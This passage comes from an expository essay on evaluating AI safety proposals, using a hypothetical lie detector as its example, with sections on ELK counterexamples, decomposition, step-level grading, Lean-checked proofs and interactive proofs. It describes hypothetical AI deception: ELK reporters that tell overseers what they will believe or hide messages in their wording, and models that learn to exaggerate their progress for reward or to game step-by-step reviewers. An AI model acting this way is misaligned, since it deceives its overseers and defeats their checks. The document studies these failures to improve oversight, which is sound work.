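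A judge can pass all these tests and still be badly wrong. A judge who gave a 99% chance to "A" and also to "A and B" would be consistent, even if the detector was certain to fail. Consistency tests are useful for ruling out judges, or for finding the subjects on which a judge is unreliable. The manager could also give these tests to human reviewers by putting the related questions in separate questionnaires.

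### Review by counterexample

If a team claims that its method works in every situation, a critic can refute the claim by describing one where it fails. The Alignment Research Center, founded by Paul Christiano, ran a contest on this principle in early 2022. The center wanted a way to train a model to answer simple questions honestly whenever the model knows the answer. It calls this problem eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

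In the center's main example, a camera watches a diamond, and an AI system called the predictor forecasts what the camera will show. A second system, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The center hopes for a reporter that accurately translates the information there, but training could produce one that answers with whatever a person watching the video would believe. The two kinds of reporter give the same answers as long as the video is accurate. If someone steals the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the second kind will say that the diamond is safe. The lie-detector team faces a similar difficulty, since it also fitted a system to cases that people could label.

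The contest worked as a game in which a proposer described a way of training the reporter, and a critic looked for a possible situation where the trained reporter would give a false answer although the predictor knew the truth. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* called the problem "unsolved in the worst case" because the center had found such a situation for every strategy it had considered. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the center assessed 30 proposals from 25 people in an early round and gave $70,000 to eight of them.

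By the end it had received 197 proposals, according to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to survive the counterexamples the center had already listed. That did not make it a solution, and the center published new counterexamples to the winning approaches. The same few ideas kept recurring:

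| Proposed training method | Situation in which it fails |
|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with what really happened, even if the video looks the same | The reporter picks at random among events that fit the video |
| Reward answers that help another AI system with a task | The reporter passes information through its choice of words, or through its answers to questions that people cannot check |
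| Penalise a reporter if another system could use its workings to predict what people believe | Training produces a reporter with workings too scrambled for another system to use |
| Penalise large changes in the answers after small changes in the predictor's internal state | The predictor stores facts as sentences, so adding the word "not" is a small internal change with a large meaning, and an honest reporter also gets the penalty |
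| Penalise a reporter for using too much of the predictor's internal state | Predicting a person's belief sometimes takes less information than finding out the truth |
| Update the reporter in small steps as the predictor improves | The predictor starts to use an entirely new way of predicting, and simulating a person is easier than learning to translate it |

The last row applies to the lie detector. The team might offer to refit its detector after every small improvement in the model, hoping that no single step would be large enough to break the detector. The counterexample is a model that improves smoothly but switches to a new way of representing the world partway through.

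Most of these counterexamples assume that simulating a person is simpler or faster than translating honestly, so that training favours the simulator. Nobody had built the systems they describe. The center admitted that it was unclear whether the counterexample to a proposal to compress the predictor's state was computationally feasible. It also had to decide how pessimistic a critic could be. A proposal that failed because the reporter could hide messages in its wording got only an honourable mention, while one that failed only under a further unfavourable assumption could win a prize. The center said that it had made many fuzzy judgement calls and that its standards had shifted slightly between the two halves of the contest.

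Experts can disagree even about whether a simple counterexample works. In *The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026), AI models proposed counterexamples to definitions of 20 ordinary concepts. For example, a game was defined as an activity done for fun, and a model answered with a stressed professional poker player who is not enjoying himself. All five human raters (the two authors and three philosophy graduate students) accepted this counterexample. But across 60 counterexamples, chance-corrected agreement between pairs of raters ranged from only 0.10 to 0.38. The human raters accepted 32% of the counterexamples on average, while Claude Opus 4.5 accepted 60%. So the manager should not treat a proposal as refuted just because an AI judge has accepted a counterexample to it.

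### How much a counterexample proves

A valid counterexample is decisive against a claim about every situation, but an unsuccessful search for one is only weak evidence in the claim's favour. Suppose one in five methods of a certain kind is sound, and a critic finds the fault in 60% of the unsound ones. If the critic finds nothing, the chance that the method is sound rises from 20% to 38%:

0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.38

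A second, equally good critic who searches independently and also finds nothing would raise the probability from 38% to 61%, but one who thinks of the same situations as the first would leave it at 38%. The Alignment Research Center underestimated how similar its contest entries would be, and most of them explored approaches it had already considered. If critics think as much alike as the contestants did, ten failed searches could provide little more evidence than one.

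The usual complaint about worst-case standards is that they reject methods that are good enough. No engineer could show that a bridge will survive every conceivable event, but people still cross bridges. The center itself said that the situations in its counterexamples may or may not come up in practice. A company that turned down every method with a conceivable failure might turn down all of them, including some that would make its models much safer.

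This is a good reason not to reject a method automatically, but somebody then has to estimate how often the failure will occur. If the team says that its detector fails on one answer in ten million and the model writes a million answers a day, the company should expect a failure about every ten days. The estimate is less reliable than one for a bridge, because the failures may not happen at random. Training selects for whatever scores best, so if the dishonest reporter is simpler and scores just as well, training may produce it every time. A worst-case standard makes more sense when something is searching for the weak point in this way than when failures are accidents that people can count and survive.

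Repeatedly repairing a method in response to counterexamples may not make it better. Drucker and Mahowald had models revise definitions after each counterexample, for up to 50 rounds. An AI judge's accuracy ratings rose a little in the first two rounds and then stopped rising, while the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. Many of the later counterexamples were invalid, so the models were often repairing faults that did not exist. The longer definitions tended to become lists of special cases. A safety team can do better if it understands why its method failed, but a reviewer should be suspicious of a proposal that has gained a separate fix for each objection.

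For the lie detector, a critic might describe a case where the next model learns in training that exaggerating its progress brings more reward, without anyone telling it to lie. If the detector has only learned to recognise instructions to lie, it will miss every exaggeration. That would disprove a claim that the detector catches all lies, though the team could still claim that it catches most of them. The manager can then ask the team to reward a small model for exaggerating and run the detector on its answers. If the detector catches the exaggerations, the critic's objection is weaker, at least for small models. If it misses them, the objection's strength in the rubric table should rise from 0.6 to close to 1, and the team would have to change the detector or narrow its claim.

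## Breaking an argument into steps that can be checked separately

A team that has to narrow its claim needs to know which parts of its argument an objection has damaged. It can find out by laying the argument out in pieces, which researchers call decomposition. A reviewer can do the same with an argument that is too long to judge in one reading, by working backwards from the conclusion as before, but through several levels:

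1. Write down the conclusion exactly.
2. List the claims that would together make it true.
3. Do the same for each of those claims, until every claim at the bottom is small enough for someone to judge.
4. Judge each of the small claims.
5. Work back up and check, at every level, that the lower claims really imply the one above them.

The last instruction still matters after the reviewer has approved every item, because the conclusion may depend on something that isn't on the list.

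### The lie detector as a safety case

In industries such as nuclear power and aviation, engineers write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Many follow a format called claims-arguments-evidence. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, and evidence is something like a test result or an inspection record. The argument is the reason the evidence, or a group of smaller claims, supports the claim. Writing the argument out separately is useful because teams often present a claim next to evidence and leave readers to work out how they connect.

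A reviewer could set out the lie-detector proposal like this:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence or smaller claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The company can deploy the next model with the detector running at an acceptable risk | The model would have to lie to do serious harm, and the company would catch it | Claims 2, 3 and 4 |
| 2. The model cannot do serious harm without lying | None | None |
| 3. The detector catches at least 90% of the next model's lies | It catches the current model's lies, and the next model's lies leave the same traces | Claims 5, 6 and 7 |
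| 4. Staff can act on an alarm before any harm is done | Staff who respond in time to planted lies will respond in time to real ones | A drill, which the company has not yet run |
| 5. The detector catches at least 90% of the lies the current model tells on request | The test answers are a fair sample of such lies | The 96% test result |
| 6. Requested lies leave the same traces in the next model | A detector that still works must be reading the same traces | A test on the next model, once it exists |
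| 7. Unrequested lies leave the same traces as requested ones | Lying is a single process inside the model, whatever the motive | None yet |

The empty cells already show gaps in the argument. The team never mentioned claim 2, and it is probably false, since a model could write faulty code without lying to anyone. Checking upwards also shows that claims 2, 3 and 4 do not imply claim 1, because the detector could miss a tenth of the lies, and one of those might be enough to cause a disaster. The team also needs to claim that the missed lies will be too few or too minor to matter.

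### Three ways to split a claim

The table splits each claim in the proposal into the premises that must all be true for it to hold. This suits a chain of reasoning, and the verdicts are simple to combine because one false premise breaks the argument.

Splitting by evidence suits a claim with several separate lines of support. To support claim 7, the team might offer an experiment on a small model, a study of the model's internals and a comparison with human liars. If the human comparison were worthless, the other two would still give the claim some support. It is hard to judge how much the lines of evidence overlap, and people need other methods to combine such uncertain parts into one estimate.

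A reviewer can check whether an experiment was sound by splitting it into stages of work. For the 96% figure, one person could check how the team wrote the questions, another how it labelled the answers, a third the code and a fourth the statistics. A mistake at an early stage spoils the later ones, however well they were done, so it makes sense to check the early stages first.

### An experiment in which each judge saw one step

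The research organisation Ought (2020) tested decomposition in an experiment run by William Saunders and four colleagues. A staff member read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that they thought was at least 90% likely to be true, or at least 90% likely to be false. They then built the best case for the claim, supporting it with smaller claims and supporting those with short quotations from the review. A second staff member added quotations as evidence against each step.

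The judges had not read the review. Each saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold. For example, a judge might see the main claim and the smaller claims, assume the smaller claims were true, and say how likely the main claim was. At least four people judged each step. A main claim counted as accepted only if every step under it passed. The analysis covers 49 claims, 24 true and 25 false, with about four steps each.

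The judges could not have done this by guessing, because when they saw only the main claim, they correctly guessed whether it was true for 20 of 51 claims. When they could see the steps, they gave at least one step a very low rating for nine of the 25 false claims and for only one of the true claims.

However, judges often disagreed widely about the same step. They also tended to believe what they read, and their average rating was above 50% for most steps, including many whose claims the staff considered false. The final verdict therefore depended heavily on how the researchers combined the ratings for a step and on the score they required:

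| Rating used for each step | Score needed to pass | True claims that passed | Share of passing claims that were true | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the lowest | 29% | 38% | 90% | 67% |
| 25th percentile | 50% | 50% | 60% | 59% |
| Median | 75% | 25% | 60% | 55% |

Rejecting every claim would have been correct 51% of the time. With the most favourable settings, the procedure accepted ten true claims and one false one, and 69% of its verdicts were correct. However, the researchers found those settings after seeing the data. The settings also let the harshest judge of each step decide, and a step with more judges is more likely to have a very harsh one.

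Ought examined the nine false claims that passed under the middle setting (the summary figures imply eight). In eight of the nine, the judges had overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world although China had banned the film. The smaller claims were that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. None of them linked his excitement to the political statement, and he was in fact excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second staff member could not point out the gap, because the rules allowed only quotations from the review as rebuttals, and no quotation can show that something is absent.

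The experiment has other weaknesses, most of which the researchers list themselves. The same person wrote each claim and the case for it, and was told to pick claims that suited this kind of case. Some judges saw several steps about the same film. In a simpler version, judges saw the main claim with a few quotations and no smaller claims. They got 65% right at that version's best settings, so there is no clear evidence that the extra level of splitting helped. The experiment also used only film reviews, where a person who reads the whole page can tell which answer is right.

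### How small errors add up

Any rule that accepts an argument only if every step passes will be hard on long arguments. Suppose a reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of sound steps, and that a mistake on one step makes a mistake on another no more or less likely. The chance that a sound argument of 20 steps gets through is:

0.95²⁰ = 0.36

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, prove a more general version for a person who questions an AI system about its claim. For each check, there is a chance that the system answers adequately and a chance that the person checks the answer correctly. Multiplying all these chances together gives a lower bound on the chance that the person accepts a true claim. Adding checks makes it harder for a false claim to pass, but also gives a true claim more chances to be wrongly rejected.

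The company could ask three people to judge each step and go with the majority. A sound step then fails only if at least two of them reject it:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

The sound argument now passes 0.99275²⁰, or 86%, of the time.

This improvement depends on the three reviewers making different mistakes. If they always make the same ones, the argument's chance of passing falls back to 36%. If 2% of sound steps look wrong to all three, perhaps because the wording is confusing, and the rest of each reviewer's 5% error rate comes from independent mistakes, the argument would pass about 63% of the time. Shared mistakes would cause most of the wrongful rejections, because voting removes most of the others.

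Mistakes can also be correlated across steps, which has the opposite effect. If one reviewer in 20 rejects everything and the others never make a mistake, a sound argument checked entirely by a single reviewer passes 95% of the time, even though the average error rate per step is still 5%.

Unsound arguments need a separate calculation. Suppose one step of the 20 has a flaw that each reviewer misses 30% of the time:

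| Reviewers for each step | Sound argument passes | Argument with one flawed step passes |
|---|---|---|
| One | 36% | 11% |
| Three, with independent errors | 86% | 19% |
| Three, always making the same errors | 36% | 11% |

The independent panel passes more flawed arguments than the single reviewer, because the single reviewer stops many of them by wrongly objecting to one of the 19 sound steps. The panel's approval is still better evidence that an argument is sound, since the panel passes sound arguments about four and a half times as often as flawed ones, compared with about three times for the single reviewer. But if all three reviewers are sure to miss the flaw because they share the assumption behind it, the panel passes the argument 87% of the time.

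When one of the three reviewers objects to a step, it seems better to look at the step again than to reject it automatically. Automatic rejection might appeal to a company that worries most about accepting an unsound argument, but a sound argument would then pass only 5% of the time. The reviewer who objects says why, and someone else checks whether the reason is good, so that a misreading doesn't get the whole proposal rejected and the other two reviewers can't simply outvote a correct objection.

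### Checking mathematics step by step

The best-known success of checking by steps comes from mathematics. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of training an AI model to grade solutions written by another model. Outcome supervision trains the grader on whether the final answer is right, while process supervision trains it on labels for the individual steps. The OpenAI team collected about 800,000 of these step labels from people, covering 75,000 solutions.

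The step grader estimated the probability that each step was correct, and multiplied these probabilities to score the whole solution. When it chose the best of many solutions to each problem, its choice had the right answer for 78.2% of 500 competition-style problems. On 234 questions from recent examinations in mathematics, physics and chemistry, the figure was 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the grader trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The two graders were trained on different sets of solutions, so the team also ran a controlled comparison with smaller models, and the step grader again did better.

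The people labelling the steps could see the correct final answer, an advantage that safety reviewers lack. Later methods relied on known answers even more. According to *LeanPRM* (2026), researchers reduced the need for human labels by having a model finish a solution many times from a given step and counting how often it reached the right answer. Other work, including *LeanPRM* itself, takes labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. Reviewers can't test the steps of the lie-detector argument by counting correct completions, because they don't already know whether the next model is safe.

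Lightman and colleagues said they did not know how far their results would extend beyond mathematics. Even within mathematics, checking steps is difficult when the problems are hard. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) cites results from Hard2Verify, a set of long, open-ended solutions that people have marked step by step. The best step graders tested when the set was released scored between 0.35 and 0.60 out of 1 on a measure that requires both accepting correct steps and catching wrong ones.

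### Checking steps outside mathematics

The broadest comparison outside mathematics gives less support to judging by steps. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained AI graders on questions from 14 subjects. Some graders judged each step and others judged the whole solution at once. Of each kind, some gave only a score and others wrote out their reasoning first. Among the score-only graders, those that judged steps did better in mathematics, as Lightman and colleagues had found, but the two kinds did about equally well across the 14 subjects. Among the graders that wrote out their reasoning, those that judged whole solutions did clearly better, and they did at least as well on separate tests in medicine and law.

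Lee and colleagues give several reasons. A longer solution gives a step grader more chances to make a mistake, as in the arithmetic above, and the written step grader helped least in subjects with long solutions. Step graders also tend to reject a solution at its first error, even if the solution later corrects it. In one set of mathematics problems, 15.3% of the solutions contained a wrong step but reached the right answer. Finally, because expert labels are expensive in law or medicine, an AI model labelled the steps, and some of its labels were wrong.

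These results do not apply directly to human reviewers of a safety proposal. The graders were fairly small models, the questions had known answers, and a grader got credit for predicting whether the final answer was right, regardless of the reasoning. A team that finds an error in its own argument can also delete the wrong step before anyone reviews the argument. The problem with length still applies, though, and so does the problem with labels, since a company would have to find people able to judge each step.

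Several studies from 2026 indicate how reliable such labels are. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), a paper on software testing, people reviewed 450 automatic labels on reasoning steps and changed 46 (about 10%). Some steps are much harder to label than others. *PRO-Step* (2026) examined AI systems that answer questions by searching for documents. When a leading AI model checked another model's labels, chance-corrected agreement was 0.82 on whether an answer was right, 0.52 on whether a search was good, and only 0.12 on whether a passage of reasoning had added anything new and useful. The last figure rests on few cases, since reasoning made up a tenth of the sample, but safety arguments consist mostly of this kind of judgement.

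Published benchmarks can hide this difficulty. For *LSR-Ben* (2026), which covers science and logic, three people looked for the first wrong step in each solution, and the researchers kept only the cases on which a majority agreed. As with the filtered pairs in the TASTE study, a grader's score is weak evidence of how well it would judge the disputed cases. Steps are also hard to check when an AI system carries out a long task by taking actions. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that it is often unclear whether a single action was correct, so researchers have to estimate this from how the task turned out. For a safety proposal, that would mean waiting to see whether the system did harm.

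Reviewers can borrow a rule from *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026), which counts a false premise as an error only in the step that introduced it, not in later steps that reason correctly from it. If reviewers of the lie detector follow this rule, someone who doubts claim 7 can still approve the reasoning from claims 5, 6 and 7 to claim 3, and everyone can see that the doubt is about claim 7. But someone then has to track which conclusions depend on that claim.

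### Four ways it goes wrong

A decomposition can omit a premise that the conclusion needs. Each reviewer then approves a true claim, and nobody is responsible for noticing the gap, as happened with the film that China had banned. Reviewers can look for gaps by searching for a counterexample in which all the smaller claims are true but the larger one is false. AI models can do some of this work. In an example from *SAFE* (2026), a model had to identify a film through its director, but it looked up a date of death without first establishing who had directed the film. A second model, which checked each step as it was written, caught the omission immediately. Gaps in a safety argument are likely to be less obvious than this one, which was between two facts that anyone could look up.

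Words can also change their meaning from one step to the next. In the lie detector's test set, a "lie" is a false statement the model made because someone told it to. In claim 3, a "lie" has to include exaggerations, misleading omissions and anything else the model might say to deceive people. A reviewer who sees only the test results will approve them under the narrow meaning, while one who sees only the deployment plan will approve it under the broad meaning. Ought found a similar problem with context. One film review called some activists "kids" and "brats", and judges took this as support for the claim that they were at high school. The critic meant that they were immature adults, but this was clear only from remarks scattered through the review. A simple check is to have the reviewers of different steps separately write down what the main terms cover, then compare their answers. The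 team can then use one definition in every step and see which steps still hold.

Sometimes each step goes slightly too far, but none is bad enough to reject. The detector got 96% of the test answers right, so it "catches nearly all requested lies", so it "reliably detects lying", so the company "can rely on the model's honesty". A reviewer might let each of these pass, although the last is far stronger than the evidence. Small doubts can also add up. If ten independent steps are each 90% likely to be true, each looks acceptable, but the chance that all ten are true is only about 35%. At least one reviewer should read only the evidence and the conclusion, because a conclusion that surprises such a reader is a sign of this problem.

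This problem may get worse when authors know that reviewers will judge each step separately. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) trained small models on school mathematics problems. Models rewarded only for their individual steps got 64% of the answers right, but their reasoning was coherent in only 22% of a sample of 45 problems. When a tenth of the reward depended on the final answer, the share with coherent reasoning rose to 60%, while the share of right answers barely changed. The sample was small, but an AI system trained to satisfy step-by-step reviewers could plausibly learn to write safety proposals whose steps look fine individually but don't fit together.

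The remaining failure is that some steps stay fuzzy however finely the reviewer divides the argument. A sign of this is that qualified people still disagree about a step after agreeing on what it means and what evidence there is. Splitting the step again can help if they were disagreeing about two questions at once, but it can also produce a dozen easy questions and the same hard question in different words.

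### Whether the parts are easier than the whole

Bowkis and colleagues point out that most existing schemes for supervising AI systems by breaking a task into parts assume that a person can judge each part clearly and correctly. They expect this assumption to fail for an overall safety assessment. One part, for example, would be deciding how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about whether the next generation of agents is scheming. Experts may well disagree about that, and a wrong answer could undermine every conclusion that relies on the experiment. Two AI systems debating the subclaims might direct the judge to the one that matters most, but the judge would still have to decide it.

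They reply that decomposition can leave some difficult judgements and still be useful, as long as people can judge each part more reliably than the whole. They add that nobody knows how far this is true of safety research. The experiments described here do not test it, because they used film reviews, examination questions and other tasks with answers that somebody could look up or work out.

Splitting a review divides a person's limited effort among several checks, so each check must be much less demanding to make up for this. Zhang and colleagues work out how much less. In their example, someone has to verify the product of two large tables of numbers, and wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a wrong result and a 10% chance of rejecting a right one. Redoing the whole multiplication carries up to a 6.2% risk of accepting a wrong result, because the person may slip. Five smaller checks with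 the same total effort reduce this to 3.3%, while a right result still passes at least 91% of the time. But these figures depend on assumptions about how demanding each task is, not on measurements of people. If the full multiplication is only half as demanding as assumed, redoing it also meets both targets.

The example also favors decomposition more than a safety argument would. Each of the five checks uses fresh random numbers to test the entire product, so a wrong result is accepted only if it passes all five. In a 20-step argument with one flawed step, only the people who examine that step have any chance of finding the flaw.

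Breaking the argument for the lie detector into steps helps with some of the work. Reviewers can check the 96% figure, plan a test of requested lies in the next model and ask the company to run its drill, all without settling anything else. They can also drop claim 2 or ask the team to defend it. The breakdown helps much less with claim 7, that unrequested lies leave the same traces as requested ones. That claim is nearly as hard to judge as whether the detector will work at all, and most of the remaining doubt about the proposal is about it. The company at least knows which experiment to pay for, and a reviewer asked to approve the whole case can refuse until someone has filled in the table's row for claim 7.

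## Accepting a result on the strength of checks, without following the whole

Splitting an argument into steps helps only if somebody can judge the steps. An AI system might write an argument so long or so unfamiliar that no reviewer can follow most of it. A reviewer can still have good reason to accept the conclusion if it passed checks that a false conclusion would very probably have failed. The clearest examples come from mathematics, where a computer can check a proof that nobody has read.

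### Proof assistants

OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that the correctness of research-level proofs is hard to establish without expert review. A proof assistant replaces much of that review with a program. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, an author writes the definitions, the statement and the proof in a programming language, and a program called the kernel checks every inference. The check is the same whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof, and it doesn't require anyone to understand the proof. Reviewers still have to trust the kernel, which is small enough for experts to examine, and read the statement to make sure it means what people think it means.

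OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* describes an early AI system that wrote Lean proofs. One example is the problem of proving that ((n + 2)! − (n + 1)!) ÷ n! is a perfect square for every whole number n from 9 upwards, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. For n = 9 the expression equals 100, which is 10². The formal statement says that some whole number x, when squared, equals the expression. If the translator had let x be any real number instead, the statement would be true of almost any formula, because every positive number has a real square root. Lean would then accept a proof that had nothing to do with perfect squares. A reader who cannot follow the proof could still catch this mistake by reading the one line that states the problem.

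The reader also has to look for gaps and hidden assumptions. Lean lets authors write "sorry" in place of a missing proof. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's Lean code for ten results announced in August 2026 contained no such placeholders. An author can also add new axioms or put the hard part of a problem into the assumptions. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026), a paper on the equations of fluid flow, openly does the latter. Lean has checked all the paper's implications using only standard axioms, but the formal library contains nothing about fluids. The facts about the equations enter as assumptions, which readers must judge on other grounds.

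Even understanding the statement can take a lot of work, because its meaning depends on every definition it uses. Hartnett's *The Effort to Build the Mathematical Library of the Future* describes how three mathematicians had to combine more than 3,000 other definitions to define one object, the perfectoid space.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which the model tried roughly 4,000 problems. The claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known open problem in theoretical computer science.

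OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, refers to Lean versions of "many of the proofs" but gives no number. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) and Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) both put the share at about 42% of the main results. The manuscripts also include companion arguments and alternative proofs, which this figure doesn't cover. OpenAI warned that some results without Lean proofs could have problems.

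OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after releasing 722. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says the company found the problems in an internal audit, but Infobae, citing Scientific American, says experts found the error behind the withdrawals.

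Outside readers have made slow progress. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean proof. Another mathematician, Melissa Lee, wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects errors in some of the proofs, possibly serious ones, and worries mainly about the proofs that Lean has not checked.

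Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* said that OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians had confirmed the results, but Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reported that the group said its involvement did not validate them. None of the claims had independent confirmation at release, and Infobae's account of 29 November describes withdrawals and corrections but no confirmations. The lack of confirmation is weak evidence against the results, because mathematicians usually take months or years to accept a major one, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* points out.

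The number of problems the model tried matters when its results have no formal proof. Suppose, for illustration, that it correctly solved 300 out of 4,000, and that 2% of its 3,700 failures looked convincing enough to publish. The company would publish 374 solutions, and 74 of them, about one in five, would be wrong. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Lean largely removes this difficulty, since an invalid proof fails however many times the model tries. But more attempts give the model more chances to find a loophole in a badly written statement.

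### When the formal proof and the paper differ

A month before the large release, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize. According to its proof, the equations for fluid flow can break down, with the fluid's speed becoming infinite. Scientific American wrote that certification in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness".

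*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge, found that the Lean code does not match the written paper. The code often sets stronger conditions on the derivatives of certain functions than the paper does, and one mismatch concerns an estimate in the paper's Lemma 8.6, so the Lean proof does not guarantee that the written proof is right. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the code contains a solution to the problem, and that OpenAI considers it possible that its models found two distinct proofs. If so, a reviewer who only needs the result can rely on the code, but a reviewer who wants to reuse the paper's method cannot rely on the code to verify it.

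A formal proof is most useful to outsiders when they can run it themselves. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) lists the steps for Navier–Stokes: compiling the code in a clean environment, examining its imports and axioms, and confirming that the formal statements match the official problem. It reports finding no announcement by 20 September that anyone outside OpenAI had done all this. In late October OpenAI announced a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, but kept it private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yapay zeka modelleri matematik, bilgisayar bilimi ve fizikte üç bilimsel sonuca* reports that Lean had confirmed the company's results, but anyone who cannot run the code has to take the company's word for that.

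A Lean proof also doesn't show that a result is new. Ten results from August came with Lean proofs, but Scientific American reported that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly.

### A weak verifier and a powerful prover

A reviewer without a formal proof may still be able to ask questions that would probably expose a false claim. Computer scientists have studied this since the 1980s as interactive proofs. A prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier with very little, and the verifier asks questions that the prover cannot foresee. In a good procedure, an honest prover with a true claim can nearly always convince the verifier (completeness), and a prover with a false claim has only a small chance of doing so, whatever strategy it uses (soundness).

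In a standard example, a colour-blind verifier has two balls that look the same to him, and a prover says that one is red and the other green. The verifier hides the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the colours differ, the prover can always tell, but if they are the same, she can only guess, and her chance of being right ten times in a row is about 1 in 1,000. By repeating the test, the verifier can become almost certain that the colours differ, even though he cannot see the difference. The test works only if the prover cannot see the coin, because otherwise she could answer correctly even if the balls were the same colour.

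Rusins Freivalds published a more practical test in 1977. An AI system claims that multiplying two tables of numbers, A and B, gives a third table, C. Instead of repeating the multiplication, the reviewer does the following:

1. Write down a column t with one entry for each column of C, tossing a coin to make each entry 0 or 1.
2. Multiply B by t, and multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by t.
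4. Reject C if the two answers differ.

Suppose the rows of A are (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the rows of B are (2, 0) and (1, 3). The correct product has rows (4, 6) and (10, 12), but the AI system has written 13 instead of 12. There are four equally likely columns:

| Column t | A times (B times t) | C times t | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Pass |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | Pass |
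| (0, 1) | (6, 12) | (6, 13) | Fail |
| (1, 1) | (10, 22) | (10, 23) | Fail |

The wrong answer passes half the time. In larger tables, a wrong answer can't pass more often than that, however the errors are arranged. For any wrong entry of C, if the coin tosses for all the other columns stay fixed, changing the toss for that entry's column from 0 to 1 changes the gap between the two answers in that row by the size of the error, so the gap cannot be zero for both tosses.

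If the reviewer tosses the coins again for each round, a wrong table passes five rounds with probability at most 1/32, or about 3%. For tables with 1,000 rows and columns, five rounds take about 30 million additions and multiplications, compared with about 2 billion for the full product. The reviewer learns nothing about how the AI system did the work and doesn't need to. But the system must hand over C before the reviewer tosses the coins, or it could choose errors that the checks would miss.

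### When an error can hide in one place

Freivalds' test needs few rounds because a single wrong number affects at least half of the possible questions. Many errors are better hidden. Suppose an argument has ten places where an error could be, one of them does contain an error, and the reviewer checks one place at random each time. Each check misses the error with probability 0.9. The chance of missing it every time is still 5.2% after 28 checks, and it falls to 4.7% after 29:

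0.9²⁹ = 0.047

A true claim now has to survive 29 checks as well. If the reviewer carries out each check correctly 99% of the time, and every slip makes a sound place look faulty, a true claim gets through only about three quarters of the time:

0.99²⁹ = 0.75

She could have a colleague repeat any check that fails, and reject the claim only if they both find a fault. Or she could check each of the ten places once instead of choosing at random. The table gives the limits for each procedure, assuming each person is right 99% of the time and mistakes are independent.

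| Procedure | Checks needed | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| One place at random each time | 29 | 4.9% | 75% |
| The same, with a colleague repeating any failed check | 30 | 4.5% | 99.7% |
| Each of the ten places once | 10 | 1% | 90% |

Checking everything once is better than random checking here, because random checking often repeats checks the reviewer has already made. Checking everything becomes impractical when the list is very long, but random checks are not much help then either. Zhang and colleagues discuss a conference schedule with 100 requirements, for example that no speaker has to be in two places at once. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time needs 332 random checks to bring the chance of accepting a schedule with a single conflict below 5%. If she sometimes flags good entries by mistake, she would almost certainly reject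 a perfect schedule before finishing those checks. Much of the theory of interactive proofs is about rewriting a claim so that one error shows up in many places, which avoids this problem.

### A reviewer who makes mistakes

In the classical theory, the verifier never makes a slip. Zhang and colleagues, in their paper of September 2026, allow for a human verifier who does. They describe each check with two error bounds. The first, q, is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the reviewer carries out correctly. The second, c, is the lowest chance that she does carry it out correctly. Together they limit how often a false claim passes the check in practice:

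chance that a false claim passes ≤ 1 − c × (1 − q)

In the example with ten places, q is 0.9 and c is 0.99, so the limit is 0.901. The reviewer keeps a running score that starts at 1. She divides it by 0.901 after every pass and rejects the claim at the first failure. To keep false acceptances to 5%, she accepts when the score reaches 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20. This takes 29 passes, which bring the score to 20.6.

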